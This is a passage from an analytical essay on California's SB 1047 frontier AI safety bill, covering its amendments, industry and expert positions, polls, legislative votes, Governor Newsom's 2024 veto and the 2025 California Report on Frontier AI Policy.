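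On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote again, this time to Newsom. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He was still uneasy about two ways the state could act before any harm occurred. The attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill, and the Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors, who would have to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. Amodei thought both were manageable if officials used these powers sensibly.

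Some later accounts, including the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, list Anthropic among the bill's supporters, but its letter was more hesitant. The letter still carried weight because Anthropic expected the bill to apply to its own models and said the burden was manageable. Anthropic had less to lose than some of its rivals, however, since it already had a safety policy much like the one the bill required.

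Others thought Wiener had conceded too much. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports that some industry experts were upset that technology companies had directed the amendments, and believed the changes had weakened the bill. They had a point about enforcement, because after the August amendments a company that ignored its duties would usually pay no fine unless harm had occurred or was imminent.

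### Liability for other people's misuse

The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee, let alone block, every use of its model. In June, Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that made much the same case and had more than a hundred signatories.

The best reply is probably in Anthropic's July letter. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court rightly doesn't blame the laptop's manufacturer, because the manufacturer could not realistically have stopped it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help with an attack. If a developer can prevent misuse at reasonable cost, it makes sense to expect the developer to try. Negligence law already works somewhat like this, since a court can sometimes hold a company responsible for foreseeable misuse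 by others.

In the June text, a modified model remained the original developer's responsibility until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed for a covered model. The privacy committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything people might do below that threshold, because it takes very little fine-tuning to change how a model behaves. They compared a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that amount.

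The final bill partly addressed the objection that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models. The California Legislature changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" and excluded harms to which the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not materially contributed. It also replaced the assurance standard with reasonable care. A developer would have broken the law only if it had been careless or had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, not merely because someone misused its model. The objection is therefore wrong about the final bill in general, but it keeps some force where developers can't control what users do, mainly with open-weight models.

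### Shutdown and open-weight models

In 2024, Meta's Llama series made it the leading American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024), Meta vice president Rob Sherman warned lawmakers that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger the open models that start-ups rely on.

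Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, wrote in *Fortune* on 6 August that the shutdown requirement would damage open-source development. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off.

This fear was reasonable in April, when the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and every copy and derivative on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. In early June, Wiener narrowed the definition to computers that the original developer or a cloud company controlled, with an exception for certain licences that the Chamber of Commerce found hard to interpret. On 20 June, the privacy committee simplified the definition so that a developer had to be able to stop only the derivatives it controlled. By the time Li's article appeared, the bill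 no longer required Meta to be able to shut down models on other people's computers. The August text added the same limit for the original model, which should have removed any remaining doubt.

The wider objection to the bill's effect on open models is much stronger, and no amendment fully answered it. The release ban would have been harder to satisfy for an open model than for a closed one, because a company cannot take back weights it has published. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, raised open models in a letter of 7 August that the committee's Democrats posted. She cited a report on open-weight models that a Commerce Department agency had published a week earlier. The report recommended monitoring the risks of open weights for the time being instead of restricting the weights.

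The effect on open-weight releases would have depended on how dangerous the models were. Meta trained the largest Llama model of 2024 with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have covered it. For a larger but harmless model, Meta could have run its tests, written up the results and published the weights as before. If the model could help a novice make a pathogen, Meta would probably have had to keep the weights private, which was the purpose of the ban. The hard cases were models whose test results were inconclusive. Supporters preferred holding back a harmless model to releasing a dangerous one. Critics thought this would deprive researchers and small companies of real benefits because of a danger nobody had yet demonstrated.

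### The burden on start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, campaigned against the bill all summer. Wiener wrote to the firm on 1 July to dispute some of its public statements. In its reply of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry.

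Investors also spread the claim that start-up founders could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would use their models. The claim had a small basis in the bill's perjury clause, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a founder who made an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have committed it. The August amendments removed the clause.

Wiener mainly answered by pointing to the cost threshold, arguing that a start-up that can afford $100 million of computing for one model, or $10 million to fine-tune someone else's, has money for safety tests. The privacy committee's staff said the requirements were "not onerous" and would not impose exorbitant costs on start-ups that train large models. Anthropic, which was only three years old, agreed that compliance was feasible.

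The objection was therefore wrong about direct costs for nearly every start-up, but it is harder to dismiss for indirect costs. Thousands of small companies build products on open models that they could never afford to train. If the bill had led Meta to stop releasing its best models, those companies would have had to pay for access to a closed model or use a weaker open one. This part of the objection depends on whether the bill would have discouraged open release.

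### Standards that did not yet exist

Sherman's letter for Meta also complained that the bill relied on standards nobody had written. This complaint applied especially to the spring versions, which required developers to follow guidance from a Frontier Model Division that didn't exist yet and let the attorney general seek heavy penalties from a company that got it wrong. Maginative, a technology news site, reported a related worry that the division would lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving field.

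Anthropic shared the concern, writing in July that safety plans were "wet clay" and that a prescriptive law could lock the industry into poor practices for years. But it still wanted the law to require a plan, and pointed out that 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such plans. In its August letter, it counted the field's immaturity as a point in the bill's favour, because developers with a legal duty to manage their risks would have to invest in learning how to do so.

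The final text addressed most of the objection. Developers would write their own protocols and would only have to consider the state's guidance. The state's audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. But "reasonable care" remained vague in a field with few established practices. Courts deal with this problem whenever they apply negligence law to a new technology, but the first developer taken to court would still have faced that uncertainty.

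When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort. That description fits the spring versions of SB 1047 fairly well but fits the August text poorly, since the August text left nearly all the technical choices to developers.

### State or federal rules

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it has serious implications for national security. He preferred one set of national rules to a patchwork of state laws.

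Several California Democrats in Congress took a similar view. Lofgren and seven colleagues wrote to Newsom on 15 August with serious concerns about the bill. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". After reading the latest amendments, the members wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, on 19 August. They credited Wiener and the Assembly with adding flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). These objections matter because they came from Wiener's own party, and Lofgren wrote that she supported some of the bill's provisions.

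Federal rules would have had advantages. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and the weapons scientists, and developers would have had to deal with one law instead of several. Wiener agreed that Congress should act but did not expect it to. Anthropic also thought the subject might belong at the federal level, but told Newsom it was worried that Congress would not act in time.

No amendment could have satisfied critics who wanted California to leave frontier AI regulation to Congress. Their objection therefore depends on whether a federal law was coming. Congress passed none in 2024 or 2025, so a state that waited for one would have had no frontier safety rules in those years. The argument about a patchwork of state laws was also weaker in August 2024 than it became later, because no other state had yet passed a frontier safety law that could conflict with California's.

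### Companies leaving California

Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, and that people had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law.

Wiener's better argument was that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill. The bill defines a developer by who trains the model and does not mention where the company has its headquarters. Wiener said it would apply to any company doing business in California. If OpenAI had moved to Texas and kept selling ChatGPT to Californians, it would have had the same duties. To escape them, it would have had to stop selling to customers in a state of about 39 million people.

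Lofgren's letter points to a more plausible version of the worry, citing a news report that Meta would not release a new multimodal Llama model in the European Union. Meta had not moved out of Europe, but it had withheld a product there because it disliked the regulatory conditions. A company could have done the same in California. This seems less likely for a company whose staff and main partners are in the state, but the possibility is real, and unlike the threat to move, it doesn't depend on misreading the bill.

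### The case for the bill

Wiener said the purpose of SB 1047 was to codify safety testing that companies had already agreed to with President Biden and leaders of other countries, LAist reported. The bill's sponsors were two AI advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and an economic policy advocacy group, Economic Security California Action.

The bill could have been as light as Wiener claimed for companies already doing the tests and still have added a lot, because the benefit would have come from its effect on less careful companies. Anthropic's August letter noted that some companies had no safety plan at all and others were vague about theirs. It also noted that nothing in existing law specifically prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results.

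Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, supported the bill because of AI's risks. In August they wrote to the state's leaders with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. The four considered the bill light-touch and the minimum needed for effective regulation. Bengio also replied to Li in *Fortune* about a week after her article, arguing that the bill would protect both the public and innovation.

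The experts argued for acting early mainly because a catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from it. The think tank CNAS likewise warned, in a passage the privacy committee's staff quoted, that governments will almost certainly act too late if they wait for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI.

The bill's endorsements were stronger than the evidence of danger. The privacy committee's staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and acknowledged that models at the 10^26 threshold might turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity specialists saw a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. This was an informed forecast, but in 2024 other informed people, including Li, were not persuaded that it justified the bill, and Newsom could not settle the matter by comparing the experts' credentials. Supporters, however,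 needed to show only that the risk was large enough to justify some months of testing and paperwork by a handful of rich companies, which is much easier than proving that a disaster was likely.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, said on 26 August that it was a tough call and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. His motives were open to question because he had co-founded OpenAI, now competed with it and was suing it. But the bill would have applied to xAI's large models as well as OpenAI's, and his support was consistent with his signing of the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

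The privacy committee's analysis opens with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter was not about SB 1047, but its argument supported the bill's whistleblower protections.

Two of its signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems safely. The day after Kwon's letter, they published a reply. They noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a legislature was about to pass some, and they argued that waiting for Congress was unrealistic. OpenAI rejected their account of its position and said that it supported federal regulation.

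In his 2023 testimony, Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency, so OpenAI's preference for federal rules was not new. But he had asked for far more than SB 1047 would have imposed. It is hard to see why a company that wanted federal licensing would oppose a state duty of reasonable care, unless it had changed its mind about regulation or did not expect federal licensing to be enacted.

On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, urged Newsom to sign. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. The signatories had inside knowledge, and some were publicly contradicting their employers. However, they were a self-selected group from companies with many thousands of staff, so the letter is not evidence of what most employees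 believed.

### The rival polls

Both sides commissioned opinion polls, and both got the answer they wanted.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians on the bill three times in the summer of 2024. It described a law that would require companies to conduct safety tests on advanced AI and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support was 59% in early July, with 20% opposed, 65% in early August, with 25% opposed, and 70% in late August, with 13% opposed.

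The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against in its poll. In its question, the Chamber described a new state agency that would determine how companies could develop AI models. It told respondents that small start-ups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out orders from state bureaucrats, and that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California.

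The bill's sponsors also did polling. A survey for the Center for AI Safety found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. A national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, which is affiliated with another sponsor, found that 78% of registered voters supported the bill.

The Chamber of Commerce's wording was the worst of these, because small start-ups fell far below the cost thresholds and the agency it described never had the power to dictate how to build a model. The AI Policy Institute's question summarized the bill's aims fairly but gave people no reason to oppose it. Hardly anyone opposes safety tests in the abstract or likes paying fines to bureaucrats. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 before being polled, so the polls are better evidence of how the wording affected answers than of what people thought of the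 bill. They do suggest that the public would not have been very angry if Newsom had signed it.

### The votes

Opposition in the legislature grew even as the bill became milder:

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
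| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

These figures come from the official action history that FastDemocracy reproduces. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release Scott Wiener's office issued on the day of the Assembly vote, gives the result as 49–15. Assembly members can add or change their votes after a roll call if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the difference.

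Fifteen Assembly members did not vote. This is often a polite way to oppose a bill in California, because only votes in favour count towards the majority it needs. Rivas voted yes despite the letter from Congress, and so did Wicks. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, also voted yes.

The bill received 30 votes in the Senate, where overriding a veto takes 27, but only 48 in the Assembly, where it takes 54. The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on the afternoon of 9 September.

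## The veto of September 2024 and the expert report that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill selected models and to the evidence behind it, but not to any particular duty, and he did not mention audits, full shutdown, reasonable care or the ban on unreasonably risky releases. He said the Board of Frontier Models would "oversee the development of these models", which exaggerates its role. The board could approve general rules and guidance but could not tell a developer what to do.

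The legislature did not override the veto, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed.

### Size and cost as the trigger

Newsom wrote that the main question in the debate was whether a law should cover models based on their cost and computing power, or whether the state should look at a system's actual risks regardless of either. The enrolled bill used both approaches, with cost and computing power determining which developers had duties and risk determining much of what they had to do. Tamarack, the fictional company from the earlier sections, would have been covered because its model was large, but whether it could release the model would have depended on how dangerous the model was.

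The objection is stronger for a large model that turns out to be harmless, because its developer would still have needed a protocol, recorded tests and a yearly audit. Early versions of the bill had exempted some of these models, but the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June.

Without a size threshold, though, the state might have had to require tests from university laboratories and start-ups too. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in reply to Newsom the month after the veto, defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for limiting the burden of AI regulation. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, similarly argued in a post quoted by thezvi that singling out the most expensive models keeps barriers to entry low for small businesses.

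### Smaller models and a false sense of security

Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He was right that the bill left such models out. It would not have applied, for example, to a model trained on genetic sequences for $5 million, even if that model could suggest changes that make a virus spread faster. Biden's executive order had set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no such provision, and its cost test would have stopped a state agency from adding one.

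The gap probably widened after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues point to R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that developers need less compute than before to reach a given level of performance. They also describe a shift towards inference scaling, in which a model gives better answers by using more computing power each time it runs. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count that additional computing. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. However, because the small model picks up abilities from the large one, distillation is a reason to check the large model carefully.

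These are reasons to extend SB 1047 to more models, and it is hard to see how they justify having no law. Extending the bill would also have covered the start-ups and universities that its opponents had spent the summer trying to protect. After the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI instead of big technology companies. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that Newsom had treated the exemption for small models as a fault, although its purpose was to spare small companies.

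Newsom also thought that a law limited to large models could give the public a false sense of security. He offered no evidence, but it is plausible that people would see a published audit of a leading chatbot and assume that someone was checking all AI. Companies' voluntary safety policies can create the same false security without a law. Wiener made a similar point in his statement on the veto, which thezvi reprints, saying that voluntary commitments are "not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He went slightly too far when he added that the companies faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers, since Biden's reporting duty was still in force.

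### Where a system is used

Newsom complained, accurately, that SB 1047's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Tamarack's duties would have been the same whether hospitals used its model to recommend treatments or shops used it to answer questions about refunds.

Many harms depend more on how a model is used than on how powerful it is. Even a simple program that ranks job applications can discriminate against thousands of people. But SB 1047 was about catastrophes, such as someone using a model to make a nerve agent. A rule for high-risk uses does little to prevent those, because a terrorist would not register as a high-risk user. Thezvi argues that only the developer can prevent such misuse without massive intrusion into everyone else's affairs.

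Newsom's next claim was less accurate. He wrote that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performs them. The bill's duties fell on the developer and concerned the model as a whole, so a shop that used Tamarack's model for refunds would have had no duties under section 22603. Thezvi is also wrong to reply that the bill did not restrict functions at all and that a developer was "in the clear" once it had released a safe model. Tamarack could not have used its new model even to summarise its own meetings until it had finished the safety assessment, and the audits and incident reports would have continued after release.

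Some opponents of SB 1047 were uneasy about what Newsom seemed to want instead. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of the bill, feared that rules for each use of AI would burden many more businesses. His example was a state policy that requires would-be government contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, predicted that opponents would regret rejecting a law limited to frontier models.

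### The missing empirical analysis

Newsom refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a study of what models can do and how quickly they are improving. The bill's thresholds did not visibly rest on such a study. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in Biden's executive order, and the cost threshold of $100 million was a round number.

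However, the bill's testing and record-keeping duties would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, and the state would have updated the compute threshold every year. The bill's weakness here was that independent researchers would have seen less of that evidence than the attorney general and the auditors.

Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of a better approach. SB 1047 would already have required California's audit rules to be consistent with the institute's guidance. The institute could not enforce its guidance, but the bill would have given part of it legal force.

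### What Newsom accepted

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he called for severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the argument that California should stay out of national security matters, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. On this he disagreed with OpenAI, which had opposed the bill mainly because it wanted federal rules.

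A law with compulsory protocols and enforceable penalties would look a lot like SB 1047. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded diplomatically to the veto, calling the bill "a promising first step" and welcoming what he took to be Newsom's agreement that many people would have to work out the rules for AI together. He said Anthropic would seek consensus the next year.

*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), a press release from the day of the veto, says that Newsom had signed 17 AI bills in the past 30 days. The bills it describes deal with sexual deepfakes, election advertisements, actors' digital likenesses, health insurers' use of AI and similar matters. SB 896 was the closest to SB 1047 in subject. Under it, the state's Office of Emergency Services would assess how generative AI could threaten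 critical infrastructure, including through events with mass casualties. The office was already studying the energy supply, and Newsom told it to examine water the next year and communications soon afterwards. None of these bills required developers to test models for catastrophic risks before releasing them.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Few commentators believed that Newsom had rejected SB 1047 because it covered too little. Thezvi, who was angry about the veto, found only one person, Ball, willing to defend even part of the stated reasoning as sincere. If Newsom had wanted a broader bill, he could have asked for one, but KQED reports Wiener's complaint that the governor's office did not engage with Wiener's office while the legislature was considering the bill. Wiener is not a neutral witness, but Newsom's later actions also cast doubt on the stated reasoning. A year later he signed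 SB 53, which again uses training compute to decide which models it covers.

The best-documented explanation for the veto is that Newsom worried about California's AI industry. On 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said he was concerned about the bill's potential "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). In the same conversation, he said he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI. He was speaking on stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and godfather to Newsom's eldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Their relationship does not establish that Benioff influenced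 the veto.

The same worry appears in the veto message, where Newsom mentions the danger of curtailing innovation. Bettors took his conference remarks seriously, and the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day.

Thezvi used share prices to argue that the chilling effect was imaginary. If SB 1047 had threatened the industry, he reasoned, shares of companies such as Nvidia should have risen on 17 September and again on the Monday after the veto, but they barely moved on either day. He acknowledged that news of damage to a source of quartz for chipmaking complicated the second comparison. The share prices are decent evidence that investors did not expect the bill to cripple AI development. They can't rule out a smaller effect, such as a delayed model or a few start-ups moving elsewhere, because that would be too small to detect in the share price of a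 company as big as Nvidia.

Newsom was under pressure from the industry. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by technology companies. KQED found that people on both sides of the industry lobbied the governor's office, along with local members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities. Piper went further and wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists", but she offered no direct evidence for this accusation about his motive. If he already wanted to protect the industry, he would have found its arguments persuasive without being under lobbyists' control.

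Pelosi, Lofgren and other Democrats in Congress had publicly criticised the bill, so Newsom could veto it without appearing to help Republicans. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested to KQED that Newsom may have been unsure what the bill would do. With so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed safer. Kousser was speculating too, but his explanation does not assume that Newsom had a hidden motive.

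Some critics thought that Newsom was preparing to run for president. Thezvi lists this as one of three possible reasons for the veto but gives no evidence to distinguish it from the other two. Polling gives the theory little support. Ball and the AI Policy Institute, who disagreed about the bill, had jointly written a more neutral question for a final survey, which presented arguments from each side in random order. It found 62% in favour and 25% against, with majority support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Still, most voters cared little about the subject, and an ambitious governor might have worried more about donors.

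Ball also guessed that Newsom had timed the announcement for a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. But Newsom had to decide by the next day.

The evidence suggests that Newsom mainly wanted to avoid harming an industry he considered vital to California. Outsiders can't tell how much of that concern was his own and how much came from lobbyists and colleagues, because they made the same argument he did.

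### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to help California develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

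Li had written against SB 1047 in August and had recently founded an AI company, World Labs, so thezvi took her appointment as a sign that the industry had won Newsom over. The report's later history doesn't really support that suspicion. The group sought out reviewers who disagreed with Li, including Bengio and Lessig, who had both urged the state to enact SB 1047, though reviewing the draft didn't mean they endorsed it.

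In December 2024, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft, take comments and finish by the summer. The draft came out on 18 March 2025. Wiener praised it and told CalMatters that his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53. A representative of CCIA, the trade association that had opposed SB 1047, was pleased that the working group had looked at existing laws, since this might help the state avoid duplicating them. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired a group campaigning for AI rules, was disappointed because he thought the draft's advice to California was mostly to wait and see, with little guidance for lawmakers on what to enact.

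More than 60 people and organisations sent comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed on 17 June. Congress was then considering a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Office of the Governor of California criticised in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). Newsom presented the report partly as a defence of California's right to act.

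The main recommendations stayed the same between March and June, but the warnings became stronger. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since the draft. They cited a result in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and noted that in May Anthropic had added safeguards to its new Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The final version also has more on how companies use models internally, whistleblowers who are not employees, the weaknesses of compute thresholds, and how state and federal rules interact.

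### What counts as evidence

Newsom had asked for policy based on evidence, and the group interpreted evidence broadly to include forecasts, simulations and lessons from history as well as harms that had already happened. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy adopted the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report led by Bengio. Policymakers who act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared, particularly if AI improves suddenly. The California report therefore favoured laws that produce more evidence, such as disclosure rules and incident reports. It also recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond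 what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

This approach weakens Newsom's main criticism of SB 1047. If forecasts and tests count as evidence, California had a fair amount in September 2024. The approach also gives the state a good reason to begin with disclosure, which is useful even if the more alarming forecasts are wrong.

The group drew its historical lessons mainly from three cases:

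- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small community who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that he had meant only to count connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. The security flaws stayed, because by then too much depended on the original design. The group concluded that governments should build in safety early.
- **Tobacco.** Manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts. The companies eventually had to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits by states and territories.
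- **Energy.** ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such predictions speculative. Independent assessment, the group argued, could have given governments the information earlier.

Several commenters on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, since AI companies publish safety policies and test results voluntarily. The group said it was not accusing AI companies of similar motives, and the comparison doesn't require bad motives. A company that knows more than anyone else about its product's dangers, and loses money if it reveals them, has a reason to stay quiet even if its managers are honest.

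The report also describes pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes. In 1984, sixteen years after the federal government began requiring seat belts in new cars, a poll found that 65% of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them. The group used these cases to show that an industry can thrive under strict rules. It did not discuss the federal requirement that manufacturers generally register a pesticide before selling it, which means that one of its models of good regulation includes an approval step.

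### Transparency and outside assessment

The group summarised its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should make them share some of that knowledge and let outsiders check it.

On transparency, Bommasani and colleagues relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the steps companies took to reduce them and 15% for the effects of models after release. They wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security and pre-release testing. They expected the cost to be low because companies already produce much of this information internally. Under their proposal, a company could keep some details from the public, such as an unfixed security flaw, or give trade secrets only to the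 government.

The group accepted that disclosure is not enough, since a company can disclose serious risks and release the model anyway. Under SB 1047, the state could have gone to court over such a release. The report relies more on pressure from customers, journalists, researchers and possible lawsuits. It predicts a "race to the top" in which companies compete to look safe. This seems more likely for a company that sells to hospitals and banks than for one whose customers want fewer restrictions.

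On the second part, the group distinguished a developer's paid contractors from independent third parties. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to look for flaws, and their backgrounds are more varied than those of a company's staff. But many companies' terms of service prohibit such research, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw risks losing access to the model or facing legal action. The group favoured a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

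A researcher with a safe harbour can test only what the company makes available, usually the released model, whereas SB 1047's audits would have given an auditor access to a developer's unredacted documents. The group supported third-party assessment more generally but did not say how often companies should undergo it or whether a bad result should delay a release. Commenters had warned that few assessors were qualified and that there were no agreed standards for them to apply.

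### Incidents and whistleblowers

On incident reporting, the group looked to fields such as aviation and medicine, where companies or professionals report harms and near misses so that others can learn from them. Bommasani and colleagues proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily. They advised starting with a narrow list of harms, because officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook serious ones. The state could widen the list as it learned more.

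The group acknowledged the difficulties of incident reporting. Research on adverse reactions to drugs and vaccines suggests that even mandatory systems miss many incidents. Someone also has to read the reports. One estimate put the cost of the federal government's planned system for reporting cyber incidents in the billions of dollars over ten years, though the group expected the benefits to be larger.

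The report's proposal only partly overlaps with SB 1047's incident rule. The group focused mostly on harm that appears after release, while the bill also covered earlier events, such as the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

The group noticed a gap in whistleblower law. Most protections cover people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. If a company promised in its safety policy to test a model for biological risks and then released it untested, an employee who reported this might have no protection. The group suggested that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports about risk, as SB 1047 would have done. It left open whether to include contractors, whom SB 1047 would also have covered, since this would expose more problems but require companies to set up more reporting channels.

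### Thresholds

The report's chapter on thresholds answers Newsom's objection most directly. Bommasani and colleagues describe four ways to decide which companies a law covers:

| Basis | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | A small company can build a powerful model |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Cost is only loosely related to risk |
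| The model's abilities | Performance on a hacking test | Nobody knows the result before training |
| The model's effects | Number of commercial users | Nobody knows the number before release |

The group's default advice was to choose the measure that fits the law's purpose. A law against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, would ideally apply to models that are good at hacking. Newsom had similarly wanted the state to look at actual risks.

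The group concluded that laws should not use training compute or other cost measures alone. Like Heim and Koessler, it thought compute might work best as a first filter. Staff at the legal research institute LawAI had commented on the draft that combining compute with other measures was better than using thresholds based on the developer. Timing limits how far legislators can follow the group's advice, because compute is the only measure in the table that concerns the model itself and that a developer can estimate before training.

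SB 1047 only partly fits this advice. It used compute as a filter and then required developers to assess risk, but it could not cover a cheaply trained model with dangerous abilities. The report gives the European Union's AI Act as an example of a more flexible design. The Act starts from a compute threshold, but regulators can also consider a model's abilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold.

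The report itself describes SB 1047's threshold incorrectly, mentioning only the $100 million cost test and leaving out the 10^26 operations.

### What the report left out

The group wrote that it was not arguing for or against any particular law. It therefore never went through SB 1047's duties and accepted or rejected them one by one. Comparing the two documents shows which duties it passed over:

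| Duty in SB 1047 | Position in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Supports more disclosure of safety practices |
| Hire an auditor every year | Supports outside assessment, without a schedule |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Supports compulsory reports, without a deadline |
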